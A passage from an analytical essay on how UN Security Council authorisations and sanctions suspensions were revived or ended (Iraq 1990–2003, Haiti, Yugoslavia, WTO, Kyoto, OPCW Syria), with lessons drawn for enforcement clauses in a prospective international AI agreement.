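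The Council set clearer terms for less dangerous matters than for the use of force. Under resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. That clause specifies the event, who must confirm it and the consequence. Six days later, in resolution 689, the Council noted that only another Council decision could end the UN observer unit on the border. A similar sentence about the use of force would have prevented most of the later dispute.

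### Air strikes in 1993 and 1998

Governments first claimed revival long before the 2003 invasion. In January 1993 Iraq stopped UN inspectors from using their own aircraft and sent groups into Kuwait. In statements on 8 and 11 January, the Council's President, speaking for its members, called Iraq's conduct a material breach of resolution 687 and warned of "serious consequences". American, British and French aircraft bombed air-defence sites in southern Iraq on 13 January. The next day Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said the raid had a mandate from the Council under resolution 678 because Iraq had violated the ceasefire.

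Britain's Foreign Office relied on this remark in 2003, and it is probably the best support for revival from any UN official. Mills and Trapp (2010), in *Submission to the Iraq Inquiry*, give good reasons to discount it. A Secretary-General cannot settle what a Council resolution means. The raid also followed Iraqi incursions into Kuwait and a missile attack on an American aircraft, so it had some connection to the original purpose of protecting Kuwait. The UN spokesman who delivered the remark reportedly added that no resolution had specifically authorised the raid, and he referred questions about interpretation to the member states.

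On 17 January the United States attacked suspected weapons sites, and France, Russia and other governments protested. France had taken part in the raid four days earlier, so its protest cannot have come from a general objection to bombing Iraq.

The crisis of 1998 was only about inspections. In resolution 1154, adopted in March, the Council warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq again denied inspectors access. China, France and Russia said they did not regard this as automatic permission to use force. After Iraq ended its cooperation in the autumn, the Council adopted resolution 1205, which condemned a "flagrant violation" of resolution 687 but did not use the term "material breach" or threaten force. On 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, known as Operation Desert Fox. Britain told the Council that resolution 1205 had implicitly revived the permission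 of 1990. Russia and China condemned the strikes.

The British government treated a statement by the Council's President in 1993, and a resolution with different wording in 1998, as a sufficient finding of breach to revive the authorisation. Members who vote to condemn a violation may not realise that another government will treat their vote as permission to bomb. If an AI agreement lets a finding revive an enforcement authorisation, it should prescribe the form of that finding and require members to vote on it explicitly as one that revives the authorisation.

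The strikes could still be evidence of what the resolutions mean, since later practice can help to interpret a treaty if it shows that the parties agree. But Jimenez Kwast, Féliz and colleagues (2010), in *International Law Submission to the Iraq Inquiry*, point out that UN members opposed the strikes of 1993, 1998 and 2001 and that the UN never approved them as lawful. They also note that the Council had already found Iraq in material breach in August 1991, in resolution 707, and that no member inferred a right to use force. The 1991 example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that does not want to attack has little reason to announce that it could.

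### A second "final opportunity"

By the autumn of 2002, inspectors had been out of Iraq for nearly four years and the United States was preparing for war. Under an early American and British draft, a further breach would have authorised member states to use "all necessary means". Jimenez Kwast and colleagues note that the sponsors dropped those words before formally presenting the draft. France and Russia also failed to get wording that required a second decision before anyone used force.

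The Council adopted resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), and the dispute concerns six of its paragraphs:

- In paragraph 1 the Council decides that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, including those in resolution 687.
- In paragraph 2, "while acknowledging paragraph 1", it gives Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and sets up stronger inspections.
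- Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration and failure to comply and cooperate constitute "a further material breach", which "will be reported to the Council for assessment".
- Paragraph 11 directs the two heads of the inspectorates to report any interference or failure to disarm.
- In paragraph 12 the Council decides to convene immediately after such a report "in order to consider the situation" and the need for full compliance.
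- In paragraph 13 it recalls its repeated warnings of "serious consequences".

In 1990 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, with a deadline and explicit permission to use force if Iraq missed it. Resolution 1441 gave Iraq another in 2002. It set deadlines for Iraq's declaration and for the start of inspections, but it set no date on which the opportunity expired and did not explicitly permit force. Resolution 1441 could therefore help justify war only if permission to use force already existed elsewhere.

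After the vote, many members said that the resolution contained no "automaticity". The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed and said it contained no "hidden triggers", but he added that if the Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said that a further breach would return to the Council for discussion. Before the vote, he had told reporters that non-compliance would be a matter for "the second stage" (UN News, *Security Council discusses latest draft resolution on Iraq, plans further talks*, 2002).

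The French ambassador described that stage differently, saying that if the inspectors reported a failure, the Council would meet and decide what to do. China said that the Council must meet again, and Russia expected it to consider the situation after a report from the inspectors. Mexico insisted that force required the Council's prior, explicit authorisation. Syria said it had voted in favour only after the United States, Britain, France and Russia assured it that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for an attack.

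"No automaticity" could mean that resolution 1441 did not itself authorise force, or that nobody could use force until the Council took another decision. The United States and the United Kingdom could sincerely accept the first meaning while rejecting the second. France and Mexico evidently meant both. This ambiguity allowed the Council to adopt the resolution unanimously, but postponed the disagreement by four months.

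### The American, British and French positions

Akande, Milanovic and colleagues (2010), in *Submission to the Inquiry on the UK’s Legal Justification*, set out the American and British versions of the revival argument. The American version has roughly these steps:

1. Resolution 678 authorised force to uphold the Council's resolutions on Iraq and to restore peace in the area.
2. Resolution 687 suspended that authorisation but did not terminate it.
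3. A material breach of resolution 687 ends the suspension.
4. Whether such a breach has occurred is a matter of objective fact, which each state may judge for itself.
5. Iraq was in material breach.

On this argument, the United States did not need a new authorisation from the Council in 2002. Its negotiators would have welcomed an explicit one, but they only had to prevent the Council from withdrawing the permission they believed they already had.

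Britain accepted the first three steps but not the fourth. It held that only the Council could find a material breach, and that once the Council had done so, the authorisation revived without another vote. The Council had made this finding in paragraph 1 of resolution 1441, and paragraph 2 delayed its effect to give Iraq a last chance. If Iraq did not take that chance, the Council had to meet and discuss the failure but did not have to reach a decision.

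France, Russia and China held that force required a new Security Council decision. There are two separate grounds for this view. The 1990 authorisation may have ended with the war, leaving nothing to revive, or the Council may have suspended it, in which case only the Council could restore it. Britain's Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, acknowledged that most academic commentators also rejected revival.

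These positions differed on which governments had to find votes in the Council. If the authorisation revived by itself, opponents of the war needed a resolution to stop it, which the United States or Britain could veto. Otherwise, those two governments needed the Council's agreement to go to war.

On 24 February 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain circulated a draft resolution in which the Security Council would have decided that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity to comply. This fitted the British theory of revival because it was a finding rather than a new authorisation to use force. The sponsors withdrew the draft without a vote because it lacked support.

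Jimenez Kwast and colleagues think this episode supports the view that the Council had to adopt another resolution. The attempt to get one proves little, since a government may want a vote for political reasons even if its lawyers consider it unnecessary. The withdrawal was more damaging to Britain, which believed that only the Council could find a breach and now had no Council finding that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity to comply.

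### Did the permission survive the ceasefire?

The rules for interpreting treaties are fairly settled. Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The drafting history is a supplementary aid. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the ICJ said that these rules may guide the reading of Council resolutions but that other factors also matter, such as members' statements at the time of adoption, other resolutions on the same issue and later practice.

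Orakhelashvili, in *Submission to the Inquiry on the UK's Legal Justification*, would apply the rules for interpreting treaties to resolutions with little change, because a resolution is also a negotiated text on which states need to rely. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser in 2003, had earlier considered this partly artificial, given the political background to most resolutions. The choice makes little difference for resolutions 678 and 687, because both approaches start with their wording and take account of the Charter.

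Christopher Greenwood, later a judge at the ICJ, made a serious textual case that the authorisation survived. Orakhelashvili quotes it in order to rebut it. Greenwood argued that, unless the Security Council sets a time limit, a resolution remains in force until it achieves its purpose or the Council ends it. The purpose of resolution 678 included restoring peace and security "in the area", and he argued that these words would be redundant if they meant only the liberation of Kuwait. He could also have cited the preamble of resolution 1441, in which all fifteen Council members described Iraq's obligations under resolution 687 as a necessary step towards restoring peace and security.

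The wording of resolution 678 nevertheless fits Kuwait better than disarmament. Mills and Trapp observe that "and to restore" peace may mean "and thereby to restore" it. Only states cooperating with Kuwait could use the permission, so Kuwait could have blocked its use, which would be an odd limit on a general mandate to disarm Iraq. More importantly, the permission would never have taken effect if Iraq had left Kuwait and met the related demands before 15 January 1991, and none of those demands required it to give up weapons of mass destruction.

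British officials took the same view at the time. In February 1991 Britain's ambassador told the Council that his government sought "the liberation of Kuwait, no more and no less". On 13 January 1993, the day British aircraft took part in the raid on Iraq, a questioner asked Prime Minister John Major whether he regretted not dealing more firmly with Saddam Hussein two years earlier. Major answered that the coalition had enforced its mandate and "had no legal authority to do more".

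Mills and Trapp also rely on the contrast between resolutions 686 and 687. The Council wrote in March that the permission would "remain valid" and left those words out in April, so it presumably no longer intended the permission to continue. The inference is reasonable, but the general affirmation in resolution 687 weakens it.

The words "remain valid" can also support the more extreme argument that the permission never lapsed. Part of Fry's article *Remaining Valid* examines the phrase and textual methods of reading it. The permission was to last until Iraq had met the demands of resolution 686, and in 2002 the Council was still complaining that Iraq had not returned all missing persons and property. On a literal reading, the coalition could have resumed the war over stolen property at any time between 1991 and 2002. That would leave the formal ceasefire with hardly any effect, and neither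 Washington nor London relied mainly on this argument.

Opponents of revival sometimes overstate their case as well. Resolution 687 declares a ceasefire between Iraq on one side and Kuwait and its partners on the other, but Mills and Trapp describe it as an arrangement between Iraq and the Council, which left individual coalition members no right to resume the war. Their argument is better without this claim, because the coalition's right to fight for anything beyond the defence of Kuwait came from the Council. The older law of armistices allowed a party to resume hostilities after a serious violation, but it could not restore a right that came from the Council. Mills and Trapp also note that the ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, not when it fulfilled them.

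In *Bypassing the Security Council* (1999), an article prompted by the inspection crisis of 1998, Jules Lobel and Michael Ratner had argued that force other than self-defence needs explicit authorisation, that ambiguous authorisations should be read narrowly, and that an authorisation ends with a lasting ceasefire unless the Council expressly extends it. They based these general rules on the Charter, which makes force an exception under the Council's control. The rules also matter in practice because a permanent member can veto any attempt to withdraw a vague permission that suits it.

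Under Lobel and Ratner's rule, the permission in resolution 678 ended in April 1991. The Council had expressly extended it in resolution 686 but did not do so in resolution 687. The rule does reward a government that accepts a ceasefire, breaks its promises and then depends on a friendly permanent member to veto a new authorisation. The Council can avoid this by writing a revival clause into the ceasefire. The rule only requires it to make that choice openly, while members can still refuse to vote for it. On the texts of 1990 and 1991, this seems the better reading, though Greenwood's argument is strong enough that the opposite view was not absurd.

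The same rule would suit an AI agreement. Suppose its council permits members to disable a particular data centre, and the offending state then closes the project under an agreed settlement. If the settlement does not mention the permission, the permission should end. Members who want to be able to revive it should have to specify which later breach would do so and whether it would extend to other sites.

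### Was a discussion enough?

Even if resolution 687 only suspended the permission to use force, somebody had to establish that Iraq's conduct had revived it. The United States held that each state could judge this for itself, which is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter. Akande and colleagues argue that this position would make the Council a passive spectator once it had authorised a war. The position also relies on the term "material breach" from treaty law, where such a breach has no automatic effect and does not permit the use of force.

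The British theory avoids some of these problems by requiring a finding from the Council, but it depends on which finding counts. Akande and colleagues accept that paragraph 1 of resolution 1441 alone would have satisfied the theory. But paragraph 2 immediately deprived that finding of its effect by giving Iraq another chance. After that, the issue was whether Iraq had wasted the chance, and under paragraph 4 any failure would go to the Council "for assessment".

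Britain replied that the Council had already decided what would count as a further material breach, so the Council only had to "consider" the matter. If the Council had meant to require a new decision, Britain argued, it would have written "decide". The Foreign Office said the wording was deliberate, because several members had tried and failed to make the text require a decision.

Orakhelashvili answers with the ICJ's 1971 opinion on Namibia, according to which an international body that fails to adopt a proposal does not endorse its opposite. The defeat of the French and Russian wording therefore does not establish that force needed no decision, and by the same reasoning the sponsors' removal of "all necessary means" does not establish that it needed one. The drafting history shows that neither side could get its preferred wording adopted, and the text shows roughly the same.

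A more basic difficulty with the British reading is that, if a meeting was enough, Britain and the United States could lawfully have gone to war even if the other thirteen members had opposed them in the discussion. It is hard to see why the Council would have insisted on a meeting whose outcome made no difference. One possible answer is that discussion lets other governments try to persuade the sponsors or offer an alternative. That is a diplomatic benefit, but it is much less than the collective control over force that the Charter provides.

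Resolution 1441 also left some doubt about who could report a breach. Paragraph 11 directs the heads of the inspectorates to report breaches, but paragraph 4 does not say who should report them. Russia and China stressed that only the inspectors could do so. In early March 2003 the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq's cooperation had improved but was still not immediate, and he asked for months, not weeks, to finish the work. His report could support a finding that Iraq had not fully complied, but it hardly showed that he had concluded inspections had failed.

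In November 2002 the Security Council found Iraq in breach, mainly for failing to cooperate with inspectors and account for its weapons. The Council did not need to know whether any weapons remained, and search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion. Obstruction of inspectors would therefore be a poor trigger for an attack on a data centre under an AI agreement, even if it is easy to prove. A government can obstruct inspectors for reasons unrelated to a forbidden training run.

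In 2006, the Council put the missing rule into a short clause in resolution 1696 on Iran and resolution 1718 on North Korea, underlining that "further decisions will be required" if additional measures proved necessary. Akande and colleagues cite these clauses as examples of an explicit limit, and they concede that resolution 1441 has nothing like it. The United States would almost certainly have refused to accept such a clause in 2002.

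### Goldsmith's advice and his public statement

Peter Goldsmith had to decide whether Britain could lawfully join the invasion. In a draft of 14 January 2003 he still thought resolution 1441 required a further decision by the Council. He then spoke to Greenstock, Foreign Secretary Jack Straw and lawyers in the American administration. The Americans told him that their one "red line" in the negotiations was never to concede that the Council must decide again, and they were sure they had held it.

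This account of private negotiations helped to change his mind. In his advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March, he accepted "that a reasonable case can be made" that resolution 1441 could revive the authorisation without a further resolution, but he could not be confident a court would agree. He advised that obtaining a further resolution was the safest legal course. Without one, the government would need strong evidence that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. He also warned that regime change could not be the objective of military action.

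Akande and colleagues find a flaw in Goldsmith's use of the American red line. They assume for the sake of argument that the negotiators succeeded completely and that nothing in resolution 1441 restricted any permission the United States already had. That was enough on the American theory, which let each state find the breach itself, but not on Goldsmith's, which required the Council to make that finding. Goldsmith had considered this difference and concluded that a requirement for a further decision would have bound both governments equally. Akande and colleagues reply that the Council could have required another decision for action under resolution 1441 without affecting a separate permission that the Americans believed they had under resolution 678.

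Their objection is persuasive. Relying on the red line is also unfair to the other delegations, because they could not know that the text they were voting for would be interpreted by what one delegation had privately refused to concede. France and Russia had their own aims in the negotiations, and Syria voted because of assurances it had received. The public statements after the vote are better evidence, although they also conflict on whether the Council had to decide or only discuss.

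On 17 March, three days before the invasion, Goldsmith published his view in a short written answer to the House of Lords. It made the same argument from resolutions 678, 687 and 1441, but now stated the conclusion as fact. He said that Iraq had plainly failed to comply, that the authority to use force had revived "and so continues today", and that resolution 1441 required only a report and a discussion. The answer did not mention that a court might disagree, the advice that a second resolution would be safer, or the need for strong evidence.

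Goldsmith became more confident between the two documents, deciding by 13 March that revival without a further resolution was the better view, not just a reasonable one. The armed forces and civil service had asked for a clear answer, and a short public statement will leave out some reservations. But the resolutions had not changed since 7 March, and the attempt to win a Council vote had failed in the meantime.

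Under the advice, someone also had to determine that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity, since that was what revived the authorisation. On 14 March Goldsmith's office asked for confirmation that this was the Prime Minister's view. Blair's office replied the next day that it was unequivocally his view that Iraq had committed further material breaches. In practice, then, the British Prime Minister made the finding, although the British theory had started by rejecting the idea that a single government could find the breach.

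### The Dutch and British inquiries

No international court has ruled on the legality of the invasion, but two national inquiries examined how their governments had justified it. The Dutch inquiry reached a legal conclusion. The Netherlands had supported the invasion politically without sending troops to take part, and in 2009 its government appointed a committee under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court. The committee reported in January 2010 that the resolutions of the 1990s gave no mandate for the war. It found resolution 1441 somewhat ambiguous but thought nobody could reasonably read it as letting individual states use force to compel compliance without the Council's authorisation. It therefore concluded that the military action lacked a sound mandate in international law.

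The conclusion carries some weight because a distinguished judge led the committee, and the committee was criticising a position its own government had adopted. But the committee was not a court, and its findings did not bind the United States or Britain.

The British Iraq Inquiry, chaired by the retired senior civil servant John Chilcot, published its report in July 2016. The inquiry had invited international lawyers to comment on the revival argument, but it expressed no view on whether the war was legal. It said that only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could resolve that question. Claims that the inquiry found the invasion illegal, or that it cleared the government of illegality, are therefore wrong.

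The inquiry concluded that the circumstances in which the government decided there was a legal basis for war were "far from satisfactory". It could not establish the precise grounds on which Blair had determined that Iraq was in further material breach. It thought Goldsmith should have given written advice explaining how the Prime Minister could take that decision without the support of a majority in the Security Council. Ministers discussed the legal position on 17 March without a written paper setting out the competing arguments, and most had not seen the advice of 7 March.

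## Suspensions with a written rule for their end, 1993 to 2021

Resolution 687 did not make clear whether the permission to use force had survived the ceasefire, and governments argued over it. The Security Council was much more precise when it suspended sanctions on Haiti and Yugoslavia in the 1990s, and when it offered to suspend them on Iraq. It wrote down who would report a failure to comply and what would happen next. The same problem has arisen with members' penalties and rights under the permanent institutions of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the chemical weapons treaty.

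### Haiti: a promise to decide again

Haiti's army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. In June 1993 the Security Council threatened an oil and arms embargo and a freeze on government funds, to start on 23 June unless the UN Secretary-General advised that negotiations had made them unnecessary. Under *Security Council resolution 841 (1993)*, if he gave this advice but later reported that the military authorities had failed to keep their word in good faith, the sanctions would "come into force immediately", without another vote.

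The sanctions began on schedule, so that clause went unused. In July Aristide and the army commander, Raoul Cédras, signed the Governors Island Agreement, which provided for a new prime minister, the suspension of the sanctions and Aristide's return. Once the prime minister had taken office, the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 861 (1993)*, suspended the sanctions from 27 August. The Secretary-General was again to report any bad faith, after considering the views of his counterpart at the Organization of American States. But this time his report could not bring back the sanctions by itself. The Council only confirmed "its readiness" to end the suspension if he reported bad faith, and it set itself no deadline for acting on the report.

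On 11 October an armed crowd in Port-au-Prince prevented an American ship carrying military trainers for a UN mission from docking. Two days later the Secretary-General reported that the army had not complied in good faith, and the Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 873 (1993)* the same day. The resolution restored the sanctions from the end of 18 October unless he reported before then that the army was carrying out the agreement in full. He did not, so the sanctions resumed. As SIPRI notes, resolution 875 added a call for a naval blockade to support the embargo.

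A new decision worked quickly in Haiti, but the case was easy because no permanent member wanted to protect the generals. Under the same clause, one permanent member friendly to the generals could have kept the sanctions suspended whatever the Secretary-General reported. The sanctions failed to restore Aristide. In July 1994 the Council authorised "all necessary means" in resolution 940, and he returned in October after American troops had landed. The Council authorised force in a separate, explicit decision instead of leaving governments to infer permission from the generals' breach.

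### Yugoslavia: return on the fifth day

The Council made the opposite choice two years later. The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had agreed at Dayton, Ohio, on 21 November 1995 to end the war in Bosnia. The next day, in *Security Council resolution 1022 (1995)*, the Council suspended its sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The vote was fourteen to none, with one abstention.

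The UN Security Council wrote two separate rules for the return of the sanctions:

- If the Secretary-General reported that Yugoslavia had failed to sign the peace agreement on the appointed date, although the other parties were ready to sign, the sanctions would return automatically from the fifth day after his report.
- If one of two officials reported that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly" to meet their obligations, the suspension would end on the fifth day after the Council received the report, "unless the Council decides otherwise taking into consideration the nature of the non-compliance". The officials were the High Representative, a civilian who oversaw the peace agreement, and the commander of the international military force.

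The rules differ for good reason. Anyone can see whether a government has signed a document, and the condition about the other parties protected Yugoslavia if somebody else caused the ceremony to fail. Deciding whether a failure is "significant" takes judgement, so the Council gave itself five days to overrule the official. An AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to admit inspectors differently from an alleged breach that depends on disputed intelligence.

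The words "unless the Council decides otherwise" also changed the effect of the veto. Governments had needed nine votes and no veto to bring back the sanctions on Haiti, but here they needed the same to keep sanctions suspended. Russia, which had closer relations with Belgrade than the other permanent members, could not have blocked the sanctions' return alone. The United States could have guaranteed their return by vetoing any resolution to prevent it. Resolution 2231 on Iran later used a similar arrangement with a thirty-day period.

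Governments therefore exercised political control over the Yugoslav sanctions mostly before a report reached the Council. The High Representative was a diplomat who depended on the governments supporting the peace agreement. The military commander had to send his report "through the appropriate political authorities", which in practice meant NATO. If NATO's members had disagreed about a report, it might never have reached the Council. Even when a finding has an automatic consequence, the decision is still political if politicians control whether anyone makes the finding.

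Yugoslavia signed the agreement on 14 December, and neither official ever made a report that ended the suspension. In mid-1996 Western governments threatened to restore sanctions unless the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, whom the UN war crimes tribunal had indicted, left office. He gave up his posts in July, but the effect of this threat is hard to separate from that of other pressure on him and on Belgrade.

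The resolution also committed the Council to ending the sanctions permanently on the tenth day after the first free and fair elections in Bosnia, provided that Bosnian Serb forces had withdrawn from agreed zones and stayed out. The resolution did not specify who would decide whether the elections were free and fair. Bosnians voted on 14 September 1996. The Council terminated the sanctions on 1 October, a week after the tenth day, and by then election supervisors had certified the results. In 1998, when the Council wanted an arms embargo on Yugoslavia over Kosovo, it had to adopt a new resolution because the old measures no longer existed.

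Some effects of the suspension would have outlasted it. The Council let governments release most of the Yugoslav funds they had frozen since 1992. If the sanctions had returned, banks could have frozen whatever was still in the accounts, but not money that Belgrade had already withdrawn.

### Iraq: a suspension that never began

By 1999 the Council had kept a trade embargo on Iraq for nine years, and inspectors had been absent for a year. The Arms Control Association, in *UN Resolution 1284*, describes the resolution of 17 December as a compromise. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq complete its disarmament, while France and Russia wanted to lift the economic sanctions. According to the United Nations (1999) press release, eleven members voted in favour, none voted against, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained.

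The resolution set up a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and offered Iraq a suspension in several steps:

1. UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency would report that their monitoring system was fully operational.
2. Iraq would have to cooperate with both "in all respects" for 120 days.
3. The Council would then suspend the ban on civilian trade for 120 days, subject to financial controls, and could renew the suspension for further periods.
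4. If the head of either inspectorate reported that Iraq was no longer cooperating in all respects, or was acquiring prohibited items, the suspension would end on the fifth day, unless the Council decided to the contrary.

The last step closely followed the Yugoslav clause, but the rest of the arrangement was much less favourable to the sanctioned state. The Council suspended the sanctions on Yugoslavia immediately and indefinitely. For Iraq it stated only its "intention" to suspend them, so a permanent member could have vetoed the start of the suspension even after 120 days of full cooperation. Each suspension would also expire unless the Council renewed it, so a veto could have ended it without any allegation of a breach. After an adverse report, a veto could have prevented the Council from keeping the suspension in place.

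This gave the United States and Britain strong protection against Iraqi cheating, but it made the offer less attractive. Companies thinking of investing in Iraq would have had to consider that the embargo could return at five days' notice. Iraq rejected the resolution and did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002. They left before the invasion in March 2003 without reporting that the monitoring system was fully operational, so the first 120-day period never began. The Council lifted the embargo on civilian trade that May, after the Iraqi government had fallen.

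Resolution 1284 is therefore evidence of what the Council could agree to write, but not of whether the arrangement would have worked. It makes the wording of resolution 1441 harder to excuse, because three years before the dispute over "assessment" and "consider", the Council had specified, for the same country, what would follow from a named inspector's report and on what day.

A five-day rule might be too slow to stop a short training run, but it would still be useful for halting chip deliveries, which takes effect over months. Other governments would have those five days to correct a mistaken report, and an agreement could separately require the suspected facility to pause in the meantime.

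### Beef hormones: when the offender claims to have complied

A permission to retaliate can also end when the offender returns to compliance, but somebody has to establish that this has happened. The WTO faced this problem in a dispute about beef. The European Communities (EC), the trade bloc that is now part of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, found that the EC had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EC kept the ban, and in July 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year. The United States imposed 100% duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. Canada received a smaller authorisation.

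The authorisation to retaliate was in force, and the dispute was about what would end it. Under Article 22.8 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, retaliation may last only until the offender removes the unlawful measure or provides another solution, or the parties settle. The article does not specify who decides whether the offender has done so.

In 2003 the EC adopted a new version of the ban, based on further scientific studies, and announced that it now complied. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties. The EC then brought a case against them, arguing that a new law should enjoy a presumption of good faith and that the two countries were judging its compliance unilaterally, which WTO rules forbid. In March 2008 a panel partly agreed, finding that they had judged compliance unilaterally by keeping the duties without first going back to the WTO.

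The Appellate Body reversed that finding in October 2008. It reasoned that Article 22.8 requires actual compliance, so replacing one law with another is not enough if the new law has the same fault. Neither the EC's own announcement nor an American denial could settle whether the EC had complied. The authorisation therefore remained in force until WTO proceedings, which either side could start, showed that the condition in Article 22.8 had been met.

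The ruling prevents an offender from ending retaliation by making a cosmetic change to its law, waiting for a new case, and then making another. It also harms a state that has complied in good faith, because its exporters continue to pay the duties while a panel examines the evidence. The EC had waited five years and still did not learn whether its new ban was lawful. The Appellate Body held that the panel had consulted two scientific experts whose impartiality was open to doubt, and it could not complete the analysis itself.

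The governments settled the American dispute in 2009, when the EC agreed to admit more hormone-free beef and the United States agreed to reduce the duties in stages. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled that the duties had lapsed under American law in July 2007, because nobody in the beef industry had asked the government to continue them. The international permission for the duties, however, had no expiry date. An AI agreement that authorises export controls could have the same problem if its members implement the controls under laws with different time limits.

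A rule that lets a tribunal decide when a suspension ends works only if the tribunal can hear cases. In December 2019 the WTO Appellate Body fell below the number of members it needed to hear a case, after the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that lost before a panel could then prevent a final ruling by appealing to a body that could not sit. An AI agreement that ends an embargo only when a tribunal confirms compliance should provide for what happens if no tribunal can sit.

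### Greece's right to trade emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade part of their allowances. To trade, a country had to meet certain requirements, including having a reliable national system for estimating its emissions. Trading was thus an operating permission that depended on the other members being able to trust a country's figures.

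Expert reviewers doubted that Greece could keep its system working after it moved the task to a different institution. They referred the problem to the enforcement branch of the protocol's Compliance Committee, whose ten members served as individuals rather than as government representatives. On 17 April 2008 the branch found that Greece did not meet the requirement and suspended its right to trade. The protocol's compliance rules required the suspension once the branch had made this finding, so member countries' diplomats did not have to agree on a penalty.

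A suspended country could seek to regain the right by asking the reviewers to look again or by applying directly to the branch. If the reviewers reported no remaining concern, the branch had to restore the right unless it considered that the problem persisted. Greece improved its system, the reviewers examined it again, and the branch restored Greece's right to trade on 13 November 2008, just under seven months after the suspension.

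Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later lost and regained their right to trade in the same way. The Kyoto suspensions have a much better record than the arms-control suspensions, but they were also easier cases. They concerned accounting systems that governments could repair, and no country gained a military advantage from a poor emissions inventory. They are reasonably comparable to a chip cluster whose operator has lost some of its monitoring records, but not to a secret project to build superintelligence.

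### Syria's rights in the chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XII lets the OPCW's Conference, in which every member has a vote, suspend a state's rights if the state ignores a request to correct a problem. The suspension may last "until it undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations".

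In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the organisation's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of these things.

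The Conference suspended Syria's rights on 21 April 2021. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, 87 states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. Russia and China voted against, but neither has a veto in the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against is enough. The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), barred Syria from voting, standing for election to the Executive Council and holding office in the organisation. Syria kept all its obligations, including those on inspection and destruction.

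The decision also set the condition for restoring the rights. They "are reinstated by the Conference once the Director-General has reported" that Syria has completed all the measures that the Executive Council demanded in 2020. The Director-General therefore determines whether Syria has met the condition, and the Conference apparently cannot refuse to restore the rights if it has. A member could still have argued that "by the Conference" required a vote, and the decision does not state what would happen if that vote failed.

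Nobody had to settle this point, because the OPCW changed the condition before Syria met it. Bashar al-Assad's government made little effort to comply before rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Losing Syria's vote was probably too small a penalty to change the government's behaviour, since Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. The new government gave inspectors access to sites, witnesses and records, but it had inherited an undeclared weapons programme that it did not fully understand. It also depended on events outside its control. In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council warned against actions that might hinder the search for remaining weapons, after developments since Assad's fall had disrupted the inspectors' work (OPCW, 2025).

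In the same decision, the Executive Council encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. The Conference did so on 28 November 2025 and, in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), authorised the Council to decide on Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The Council no longer had to wait for Syria to complete everything required of it, or for the next annual Conference.

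The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), credits the decision to consultations led by Qatar. According to Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". AP (2026) notes that no other member had faced such a suspension, and that the decision came a day after Washington announced it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

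Syria had not met the original condition. Fadel Abdulghany, director of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, counts nineteen of twenty-six issues as still unresolved on 29 June 2026. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, he nevertheless regards the decision as consistent with continued oversight because Syria's obligations and the investigations remain in place. On the same day, the Executive Council approved a destruction plan and arrangements for inspecting two storage sites.

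The OPCW had reasonable grounds for its decision. The old condition would have penalised a cooperative government, possibly for years, for secrets its predecessor had kept, and the Convention's own wording, "undertakes the necessary action", is less demanding than completion of every measure. But the members replaced a test that the Director-General could apply with a political judgement about progress. They wrote that the change "does not create any precedent", though another suspended state can still ask for the same treatment. It would have been better to set two conditions in 2021, restoring some rights for full access and the rest for completion.

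The work in Syria was continuing in November 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. She said they had also found more suspected equipment early in November.

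### Who had to win the vote

| Case | Who makes the finding | What follows | Time limit | Outcome | Who has to win a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
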